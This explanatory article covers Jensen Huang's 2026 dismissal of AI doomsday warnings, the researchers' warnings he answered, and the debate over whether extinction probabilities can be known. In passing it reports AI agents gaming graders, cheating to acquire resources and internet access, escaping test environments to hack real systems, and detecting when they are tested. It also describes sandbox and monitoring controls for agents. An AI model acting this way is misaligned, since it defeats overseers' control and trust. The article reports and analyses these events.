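# Jensen Huang's criticism of "cheap" AI doomsday warnings

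## What Huang said in Berlin and what led up to it

Jensen Huang is a co-founder and the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the computing for modern artificial intelligence (AI). On 22 October 2026 he said at a company conference in Berlin that warnings that AI could end human civilisation were untrue, "made up" and "cheap". He had been making much the same argument for three months in interviews and at conferences. His opponents included researchers at AI laboratories, the executives who run them, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that today's AI is built on.

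A doomsday warning here means a public statement that AI could or will kill or permanently disempower most of humanity. Warnings about jobs are separate, although Huang often rejects both together. Some of the most prominent doomsday warnings of 2026 came from people inside the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

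Those companies need Nvidia. Training a large model takes vast numbers of specialised processors working together in data centres, and Nvidia designs the processors and much of the software that runs on them. Axios describes it as a major partner and supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Huang ran the company continuously for 33 years, until November 2026. In *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that he built it into a roughly $4 trillion company at the centre of the AI boom. He owns about 3.6% of it, worth roughly $140 billion at that valuation. He knows the hardware side of AI about as well as anyone, and a great deal of his money depends on its growth.

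### The remark of 22 October

The English wording comes from a short AFP wire report, *Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings* (2026). It quotes one complete sentence from Huang on whether the warnings are true. "When you say that it will be the end of the human civilisation," he told the conference, "first of all, it's not true." AFP paraphrases the rest of his verdict, writing that such statements generate "headlines" but were "made up" and "cheap", and quotes only those words directly.

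VnExpress' *Jensen Huang* (2026), a Vietnamese report, gives more context for that sentence. Huang first says that talk of civilisation ending does not help people towards an optimistic future, then adds that it is not true. He also says that people should keep asking hard questions about safety and jobs, as long as they do not invent things. He therefore accepts questions about risk and applies "made up" to announcements of the end, although the headline alone would suggest that he was dismissing every worry about AI.

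It is less clear what "cheap" described. AFP's opening sentence calls the warnings "cheap" attempts to grab headlines, but further down AFP applies the word to the statements themselves. VnExpress also applies it to the warnings, translating it as *rẻ tiền*, which, like the English word, can mean either inexpensive or tawdry. Both reports put the word right beside the mention of headlines, so the most natural reading is that Huang meant a cheap way of getting attention. That would make it a complaint about the warnings' quality and motive, adding nothing to the claim that they are false. Without the full sentence, though, the word can't support a firm interpretation.

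In the rest of his message, Huang urged the world to approach AI with "responsible optimism". He said people who care about the future "past our own lives", or about sustainability, should see this as "the perfect time" to build AI. "Don't try to stifle AI," he added. Those who issue doomsday warnings also appeal to the interests of later generations, so Huang was using the same concern to argue for building AI, as well as disputing their forecast.

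VnExpress, drawing on the technology news site The Register, reports that Huang credited the data-centre boom with creating work for builders, plumbers, electricians and network engineers in the United States. He estimated the total at a million jobs. When asked about people who lose their work to AI, he said that technological change always ends some jobs and creates others.

### The tour and the keynote

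Huang was speaking at GTC Berlin, an Nvidia conference for developers and investors and the last stop of a European tour. AFP reports that during the tour, Nvidia pledged to invest nearly $10 billion in Europe's technology sector. But *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (McHugh, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports Huang as saying that Nvidia had invested $10 billion in European startups and partners over the past year. The two figures may well describe the same money, but the reports do not make clear whether it had been pledged or already spent.

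On 21 October, the day before the remark, Huang gave an upbeat keynote to some 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists at the Tempodrom auditorium. McHugh writes that Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75% in the United States. To address this shortage, Huang pitched a ready-made computing centre in a box like a shipping container, which he said would cut the time to set up a data centre from months to days. The message "Don't try to stifle AI" therefore also supported what he was selling that week.

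In the part of the keynote on safety, Huang presented OpenShell and Sentry, two products for controlling agents, which are AI models that take actions on a computer by themselves to reach a given goal. Hong (2026) explains how they work in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*. OpenShell puts an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools, networks and credentials it can reach. Sentry runs on separate Nvidia processors and monitors the agent from outside. Nvidia says that if the agent tries to cross its boundary, Sentry can quarantine and stop it within milliseconds.

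About twenty minutes into the talk, protesters stood on chairs and unrolled a banner with a Greenpeace logo that told Nvidia to "clean up your dirty business". One of them asked what the company was doing about its chips in Russian drones. Ukraine says that Nvidia's Jetson Orin chips have turned up in such drones and in a cruise missile (Stanciuc, 2026, *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang*). A protester also raised "environmental destruction". Huang told security staff to go easy on the protesters. "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote," he said as they were led out. The protesters complained about harm they believe is happening now and did not mention extinction. Only the month before, Huang had told governments to concentrate on present harm.

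### From "complete nonsense" to "cheap"

Huang's statements leading up to Berlin began on 23 July, when Axios published an hour-long interview with him. He gave it in Fort Worth, Texas, at the opening of a new phase of a plant that makes AI systems for Nvidia. He used the phrase "complete nonsense" for both the idea that AI would be the end of humanity and the forecast that it would destroy half of American jobs.

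Huang had already made much of his later case in that interview. He said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" shape policy and to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He also questioned motives, saying that some companies, which he did not name, hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

In August he said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, which fits less well with his other statements. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, treats his September statements as a hardening of that position. The two are logically compatible, since a person can think catastrophe impossible and still want a careless laboratory to slow down. But the August advice implies that a laboratory might have reason to feel out of control, which is hard to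 reconcile with "complete nonsense".

In early September, at an event of the G20 group of major economies, Huang argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone. Hong reports that he compared AI with the car, a technology that became safer as it advanced. The comparison was new, and it adds to his argument by implying that slowing AI's development would also delay making it safer.

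Huang gave the fullest version of his criticism at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, reports that President Trump rang during the session to call AI fears a hoax, that Huang agreed, and that Huang also praised an Anthropic whistleblower at the event. The most detailed account of Huang's reasoning is a Chinese report by 龙 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*. Huang was criticizing a recent post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that estimated the chance of extinction. Another Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), gives the estimate as 10%.

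Five weeks before he used the phrase in Berlin, Huang called the number made up. He also said it was irresponsible for educated people who work in a laboratory and have the title of researcher to make such a prediction, because their standing makes it frightening. He acknowledged that the safety passages in Amodei's post deserved serious attention.

Three further arguments seem to have been new on that stage:

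- Alarming forecasts about AI have a bad record. Huang went through several, among them the prediction that AI would replace radiologists within five years.
- Recursive self-improvement is ordinary engineering. The term refers to AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. Huang said that some people had turned it into a weapon, to suggest a technology spiralling out of control. A company can run such a process internally, he argued, but it must evaluate and test the product before releasing it, and that is where the control lies.
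- Outside assessors should check the laboratories, much as auditors check a company's accounts.

Huang's answer on self-improvement is the most technical thing he said all autumn, but it has a gap. Testing before release protects the public from a bad product but does less about an AI system that causes trouble inside the laboratory before anyone has decided to release it.

Within days Huang told CBS News that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was "0%". He said the claims made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added, "I don't know what their motives are." VnExpress reports that he suggested a wish for attention or a political purpose. This was a broader charge than in July, when he had spoken of companies seeking favourable rules. Individual researchers, who have no market position to protect, can also be accused of wanting attention, and this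 accusation is the closest precursor to his Berlin remark about headlines.

The CBS interviewer also asked Huang why the public should trust the leading maker of AI chips on AI safety. Huang replied that Nvidia's success depended on the safe deployment of its products and services, and that the company's value would fall otherwise. On speed, he said, "We should go as fast as we can ..."

Huang took that thought further in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which Dina (2026) covered on 23 September in *'Don't ship the product'*. He said that laboratories that cannot control their models should not ship them, and he again backed auditors. He also called Hinton's warnings irresponsible, extending the charge from company heads and their staff to a scientist who runs no AI company.

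Five days later Nvidia released the Open Agent Safety Platform, which contains OpenShell and Sentry. An Nvidia vice president said it could have stopped a breach earlier in the year, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the press release Huang said that AI's potential "will only be realized if we solve AI safety". So he thinks AI still poses dangers, but that engineers can deal with them and that they do not include the end of the world.

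Huang said very little in Berlin that he had not said before. "Not true" restates the "complete nonsense" of July, and "made up" comes from the All-In stage. The charge of headline-seeking dates from CBS, and the complaint that gloomy talk does harm from Axios. As far as the reports show, only the word "cheap", the slogan "responsible optimism" and the appeal to a future beyond our own lives were new. The reports also do not include most of his reasons: the failed forecasts, the testing before release and the auditors. The Berlin lines are a very short version of the arguments he made in September, which are a better basis for judging his criticism.

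### Resignation and return

Three weeks after the speech, on 12 November, Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director, following press reports about his personal relationships. Nvidia appointed its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and made Harvey C. Jones the first chair of its board. Martin (2026) recalls in *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* that Jones ruled out Huang's return on 18 November. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to restore Huang to all three positions, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), while Kress remained chief financial officer and Jones stayed on as chair. By early December Huang was presenting on stage for Nvidia again, as AFP's *Between hearings, Huang makes return to Nvidia stage* (2026) reports.

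None of this was about his views on AI. Nvidia's announcement of 12 November covers the succession and the running of the business, and does not mention AI risk. In the parts of the 23 November announcement that Xinhua and Martin report, the board says it is satisfied with Huang's candour and ability to lead, and confident that his return poses no risk to national security. Huang speaks there of "the beginning of a new industrial revolution", which fits the optimism of his Berlin speech, but he neither repeats nor withdraws what he said about doomsday warnings.

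## What the doomsday warnings claim

In Berlin, Huang was answering people who say that AI "will be the end of the human civilisation". The best-known warnings of autumn 2026 came in September from staff and executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, and they rarely use the word "will" in that way. The wording matters because a claim that something could happen may be true even if it never does.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

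Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time (9 September in Europe). He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. By his own account, he was at Anthropic for only four months of that time.

Coxon explained himself in seven posts on X, which *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes at length. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses people at everything, including science and military planning. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, which Huang later called ordinary engineering.

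The sentence that made the headlines is about what AI developers believe. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes Coxon as saying that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and Coxon gave the end of the decade as the date. He plainly shares the belief, but read literally, his sentence is true as long as developers believe this, even if they are wrong about AI. Anyone can check what developers believe by asking them, and several answered within a day.

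Coxon made one flat prediction, about what AI systems will be able to do. "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything," he wrote, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), adding that they would also acquire real power and resources. He went further in interviews than in his posts. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) says he told the Wall Street Journal that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. Hamiel (2026), a hostile critic, reports in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* that Coxon also spoke of a strong chance that everyone will die in the immediate future. This is the most alarming wording attributed to him, though it describes a chance rather than a certainty.

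Coxon said a little about what people were supposed to do, although Forlini (2026) complained that he never did. In the sixth post, Coxon wrote that the remedy "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In the last one, which Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces, he asked researchers whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". RL is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a grader rewards a model's attempts that score well. Hopkins adds that Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American laboratories to pace themselves.

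He worked on making models capable, not on alignment, which is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He was objecting to a race that everyone could see and reporting how frightened the people running it were, rather than exposing a hidden breach of the rules.

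### What his colleagues and their chief executives said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Hubinger is the person responsible for this work.

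People often repeated the figure without two qualifications. Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all* reports that the estimate was Hubinger's own and that Anthropic had announced no official number. Hubinger also considers the risk from current models low. He worries about superintelligence that emerges through recursive self-improvement, so the 10% is a forecast about machines that do not exist yet.

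Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a much weaker statement, writing that the time "calls for extreme caution". According to paddo, two members of OpenAI's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the laboratories should slow down. paddo thinks these replies explain why Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation from OpenAI over safety.

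Marks named the feared outcome as "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad, and uses a standard formula from risk analysis to show what he finds missing:

R = H × E × V

R is the risk, H the probability of the hazard, E the value of what is exposed to it, and V how vulnerable that is. If E includes every human life from now on, R can be huge even when H is tiny, so it matters a great deal what the hazard is. Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. That is a fair criticism of much of the public debate, but less fair to Hubinger, who named a specific hazard.

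Vagueness about outcomes is also a problem. Hamiel objects to a survey chart that combines extinction and disempowerment, because losing power is not the same as dying. Hamiel gives disempowerment a probability above zero but calls Coxon's claim of extinction preposterous. Many people may hold both views, and a single figure for "doom" hides this.

More than 1,300 laboratory employees also signed a letter, which Dina describes as being about incentives. The signatories say each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own, and they ask for third-party safety auditors, among other things. Huang had already called for auditors himself, but he rejected the signatories' account of the pressure.

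Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He began with recursive self-improvement ("including at Anthropic") and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, two concerns that Coxon had also raised. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". His proposal was milder than Coxon's ban. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By paddo's account, Anthropic would set its own speed and invite evaluators to watch. Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*, adds that Amodei proposed international cooperation and independent evaluators to check for common safety standards. In the passages that paddo quotes, Amodei gives no date for a catastrophe and no percentage chance of one.

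According to 虎嗅网's report on the All-In Summit, Huang attacked a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction that appeared in a post by Amodei. Hubinger had published a very similar number a few days before. Either both men gave such an estimate, or someone at or after the summit confused the two Anthropic employees.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used to argue that regulation would hinder AI companies, but Hong writes that Altman has since taken up Amodei's message. By mid-September, both men were calling for a slower pace while their companies kept building AI.

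### Prediction, estimate and conditional warning

Three different kinds of statement pass for "saying that AI will end the world".

- A prediction has the form "X will happen by this date". It is wrong if the date passes and X has not happened.
- An estimate has the form "X could happen, with probability p". The survival of humanity would not refute a 10% estimate, which implies a 90% chance of exactly that. To reject it, a critic has to argue that p is much lower.
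- A conditional warning has the form "X will happen if people do A", or "unless they do B". It can be true although X never happens, because people may heed it and not do A.

The writers who come closest to saying outright that AI will end in catastrophe belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a similar conditional claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But these writers do not regard extinction as inevitable. *The Problem* says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe, and a post marking the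 book's first anniversary, with the same main title (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), celebrated "still being alive and fighting".

| Who | Claim | By when | Chance given | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI systems will be superhuman | "Soon" | None; stated flatly | Prediction, of ability only |
| Coxon | AI could kill everyone, as its builders believe | End of the decade | No number | Estimate without a figure |
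| Hubinger | AI could kill all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% | Estimate |
| Bensinger and colleagues | Superintelligence built with current methods leads to extinction | No date | "Expected outcome" | Conditional warning |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI | No date | None; stated flatly | Conditional warning |

Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% estimate would go in the same row as Hubinger's figure. The employees' letter and the executives' calls are proposals about how to develop AI, so they do not fit the table.

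An estimate and a conditional warning can sound far apart and still come from the same view. Suppose that someone thinks extinction 90% likely if superintelligence arrives in the next decade, thinks its arrival 12% likely, and sees no danger otherwise. The overall chance is then 0.90 × 0.12, or about 11%. This person could sign MIRI's warning and Hubinger's estimate on the same day. (The numbers are invented for the example.)

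None of the statements in the table is the one Huang attacked in Berlin, because none says unconditionally that AI will end civilisation. People do shorten "they say it may" to "they say it will" in everyday speech, so it would be petty to make too much of one verb in a conference remark. Huang had also attacked the estimates themselves in September. But "it's not true" is a complete answer only to a prediction. To answer Hubinger, Huang would need a reason to think the chance is negligible. To answer MIRI, he would need to show either that superintelligence built with today's methods would be safe or that nobody is going to build it.

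### Where the year 2030 came from

In his best-known denial, Huang told CBS News that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world." None of the people above had named that year. It seems to come from Coxon's "end of the decade", which journalists reported in several ways. According to the headline of *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears* (Italiano, 2026), the laboratories believe that AI can kill everyone "By 2030". The Associated Press wrote more cautiously that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

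Hubinger's forecast was changed in a similar way. "Within the next decade", written in September 2026, means by September 2036. The summary of paddo's post has "over 10% this decade", which cuts the period by more than half and makes the forecast far more extreme. Huang's "0%" for 2030 therefore contradicts Coxon's claim but does not cover most of Hubinger's ten years. It also does not contradict the MIRI warnings, which have no date.

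### The argument behind the warnings

Coxon, Hubinger and the MIRI writers differ about how likely disaster is and what to do about it, but they share most of an argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI may soon exceed the best human researchers.
2. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals could escape correction.
4. Competition discourages any one company from slowing down.
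5. Therefore catastrophe is a serious possibility.

Bensinger and colleagues defend a stronger version. They think a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals and that building one with such goals would be lethally dangerous, so they treat disaster as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. Agreement between the two camps is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hubinger used to work at MIRI. The weaker version is the one to test here, since Huang's "not true" is right only if even that version is false.

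### How fast ability is growing

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has a measure relevant to the first premise. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out how long a task can take people before the model fails more often than it succeeds. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. METR found in a March 2025 study that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year.

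That study predates the models that alarmed people in 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that during 2025 agents became able to automate software tasks that take hours, and that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. They are arguing for alarm, and hacking is not the same as research, but both developments are consistent with METR's trend.

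These results apply best to programming tasks with a clear measure of success. Such tasks are a large part of AI research, but researchers also have to choose which questions are worth months of effort and notice when a promising result isn't real. Growth this fast can also stop. Models still fail half the time on tasks at the limit of their time horizon, so somebody has to catch the failures.

Hamiel raises a different objection, that Coxon's fears assume a rapid takeoff through recursive self-improvement, "something we don't have evidence for today". The progress on software tasks strengthens the case that AI can do much of the work such a process would need, but it does not show that each generation of models will build a better one faster than the last. Experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is. Still, the first premise requires only that AI outdo the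 best human researchers, which could happen without a runaway process, and the trend supports the warnings on that point.

Bensinger and colleagues use the board game Go to argue that AI progress need not stop at the human level. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing a match against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it much easier to practise than running a laboratory, but the example still counts against the idea that human ability is a natural stopping point.

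### Whether training gives the intended goals

In reinforcement learning, developers want a model to do a task well, but they can only reward it for getting a good score from a grader. The model might learn the goal of doing the task well or the goal of getting high scores. As long as the grader rewards only good work, the model's behavior doesn't show which goal it learned.

The difference shows when a model scores well without doing the job as intended, as models sometimes do by exploiting their graders. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a case from the summer of 2026 in which swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access.

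The strongest objection is that such behaviour does not show what caused it. The agents may have learned to value a high score for its own sake, or they may only have taken a shortcut that nobody had clearly forbidden. Even if they do value high scores, that is very different from wanting to take over the world.

Companies normally add safety training before they release a model, but that may not remove the problem. Safety training often relies on graders too, so a model that has learned to get high scores from graders could do well without acquiring the intended goals. Such cheating supports the second premise, that training is unreliable. It gives much less support to MIRI's claim that a superintelligence would very likely have the wrong goals, because nobody knows how this tendency would change in far more capable systems.

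### Whether a system could escape correction

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, including Hugging Face's. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, about two months before the company disclosed it. So systems well short of superintelligence can already get past some of the barriers around them.

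Tests may also fail to show how a model would behave elsewhere. Coxon told Mills that models recognise when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that detects a test might not behave differently, but the possibility makes good test results weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Developers may therefore miss faults they would otherwise correct.

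However, correction eventually worked. Both companies paused some evaluations and added monitoring and guardrails. Hamiel advises asking anyone who predicts extinction exactly how it would happen, because the usual reply, that a sufficiently powerful AI will "figure it out", is "magic, not technology". Hamiel argues that people would surely notice a runaway factory long before it consumed the planet, and that they can easily manipulate AI systems in turn.

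The demand for details is reasonable up to a point. A beginner playing a Go champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of the champion's moves. But that confidence rests on the long record of champions beating beginners, and there is no such record of machines against humanity. The real world also has obstacles that a board game lacks, such as the time it takes to build things and the number of people who would have to be fooled.

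The argument has no direct evidence for this step. Nobody has observed an AI system that permanently resisted correction, and nobody has shown that such a system could go on to kill or disempower most of humanity. Hamiel quotes a report by RAND, an American research institute, whose researchers could not show in any of their scenarios that AI could definitely create an extinction threat, but also "could not rule out the possibility". Hamiel sees this as the usual reluctance to rule out anything, however improbable. It is just as consistent with a real risk that is hard to study. Direct proof of this step could hardly exist before the disaster, so its absence does not make the step false, but it leaves a great deal to judgement.

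### From the premises to the conclusion

The fourth premise is that competition might lead companies to carry on even when they see the danger described in the first three. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes and race anyway, because "they believe no one else will act responsibly".

A person can accept the conclusion without being sure of the premises. Someone who gave each of the first three a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of an AI system escaping correction at 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The chance of extinction would be lower, since some escapes would not cause extinction. Someone who gave each of the three a 10% chance would put the chance of escape at 0.1%. Both people could accept all the evidence described above, because none of it measures how a superintelligence would behave.

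## Whether the chance of catastrophe can be known, and whether it is zero

Two people can look at the same evidence and put the chance of catastrophe at 12.5% and 0.1%, so it is fair to ask what such estimates are worth. Huang thinks they are worthless. In September Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of disaster. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang replied, according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*. He added that coming from a scientist did not make the estimate scientific.

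A few days earlier, Huang had given his own estimate for 2030 in the CBS interview that Hong quotes, saying, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." He made the same complaint about science in that interview, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026).

Dina points out that "not grounded in science" is a claim about evidence, while "0%" is a claim about probability. The first makes the second harder to defend, because if nobody has the evidence to support 10%, it is not obvious that anyone has the evidence to support zero. Huang was more guarded in an earlier interview reported by TechSpot. Asked about Elon Musk's 20% chance that AI could destroy humanity, he gave no direct answer and said that nobody really knows how AI will affect our lives.

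### What Hinton estimated

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

Hinton's estimates vary in the outcome and period they cover. In late 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance of human extinction within 30 years, according to a summary of the Guardian's report *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* reports that he gave the same range at a Las Vegas conference for AI wiping out humanity "one day". He told the journalist Nicholas Thompson there was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Fortune quotes him giving 10–20% for AI taking over, which some people might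 survive. In Scribner's account of the Klein interview, the 10–20% is for "societal collapse", which is milder than extinction.

Hinton called the figure a "wild guess" in the interview that Fortune quotes. Scribner writes that Hinton used the same words to CNN in August 2026 and said there was not enough evidence to work out precise probabilities. He told Thompson that such numbers were "all just gut feelings".

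Hinton's most recent statement is his most alarming. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that he told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable enough estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, though nobody really knows how to estimate it. He was responding to Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, which the site mistakenly credits to Jacob Coxon. Hinton said he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be 10 or less.

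A probability that stays near 10% while the period shrinks from 30 years to 10 plainly didn't come from a model, so Huang is right on that point. Hinton also said on *Newsnight* that it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%. That is hard to reconcile with his admission that nobody knows how to estimate it, because someone who can't justify 10% can't easily rule out 1%.

### How both numbers could be right

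Huang's zero stops at 2030, so it covers an even smaller share of Hinton's decades than of Hubinger's ten years. The chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is the sum of two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(by the end of 2030) + P(after 2030)

If the first part is 0% and the second is 15%, the total is 15%. A person who thinks superintelligence is at least five years away but would be very dangerous could therefore agree with both men.

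How much of Hinton's estimate falls before 2031 depends on how he would spread it over time. Suppose the chance is the same every year, and call it h. For a 10% chance over 30 years,

(1 − h)^30 = 0.90, so h ≈ 0.35% a year.

The period from Huang's interview in September 2026 to the end of 2030 is a little over four years, so the total risk is about 1.5%. If the same 10% covers only 10 years, h rises to about 1% a year and the total by the end of 2030 to about 4.4%. The risk is probably not spread evenly, since the danger is supposed to come mainly from systems that do not exist yet, which would put more of the risk in later years. But the shorter Hinton's window is, the harder it is to accept both his estimate and Huang's.

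### What kind of number this is

A life insurer who says that a 40-year-old has a 0.2% chance of dying this year is reporting a frequency, measured by counting deaths among many 40-year-olds. Nobody can count how many civilisations built superintelligence and how many of those survived, so Hinton's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes an event will happen.

Subjective probabilities are not necessarily arbitrary. One way to give them a meaning is through bets. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance should be willing to bet a dollar on it for winnings of $9 or more, though this doesn't work for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. Another way is calibration. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten should happen.

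Judgements of probability can be informative even when there is no frequency to count, because some people are measurably good at making them. Researchers call these people superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines them as people who came in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a public site for geopolitical forecasts. It also cites evidence that they stayed accurate for several years.

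But researchers found this out by waiting for the answers, which takes only six months for a question about an election six months away. Hinton's question won't have an answer for decades, and he can't practise on past cases because humans have never gone extinct.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor would ignore the numbers

Huang did not explain what scientific grounding would look like. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had done so two years earlier in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which makes his point much better than he did.

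Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that if a government wants to restrict companies and researchers because of a risk, it should be able to justify its estimate of that risk to someone who doubts it. They see three ways to do so.

Forecasters can estimate some risks from past cases. This works for car accidents and reasonably well for earthquakes, but it requires a set of similar events, and critics of such forecasts argue that human extinction by AI has none. Comparing AI with earlier technologies, or humans with the species they displaced, doesn't settle the question because people can dispute whether the comparison is fair.

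Forecasters can also reason from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact, although nobody has seen one, because they understand orbits and can count asteroids. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how advanced AI systems will behave or how societies will respond.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that good forecasters exist but doubt that anyone can show skill on this kind of question. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it does not happen. Their penalties are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. The difference is so small that a single misjudged election would outweigh it, even though the first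 person thought the disaster a hundred times as likely as the second did.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety and then count as experts on it, and because people tend to overestimate very small chances. They still favour government policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, but oppose restrictions on AI development that make sense only if the risk is large.

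### What the warners can answer

One reply is that a government cannot avoid taking a view on how likely catastrophe is. If it declines to restrict AI because the risk is unproven, it is acting as though the risk is small enough to accept. Its decision still relies on an estimate, which is harder to check if left unstated.

Governments also act on guesses of this sort. Mark Bowden recounts in *The Finish* (2012) that before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, intelligence officials gave very different probabilities that he was there, from about 95% down to 40% or lower. They had no known frequency on which to base these estimates. President Obama treated the probability as roughly even odds and ordered the raid. The comparison is limited because those analysts had photographs of a real building and could find out within hours whether they were right.

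Hinton's reply does not depend on the exact figure. Constantin reports that Hinton said in October he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. Hinton added, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

The passenger example is a good answer to anyone who thinks 10% is too small to matter, but it doesn't address Huang's question about where the 10% came from, because the passenger is simply told the figure. The passenger also loses little by waiting for the next bus, whereas abandoning or delaying AI would mean giving up whatever medical and economic benefits it brings.

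The example does get at something useful, which is that a decision often needs less than a precise probability. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens and C the cost of a measure that would prevent it. The measure is worth taking if

p × L > C, or in other words p > C / L.

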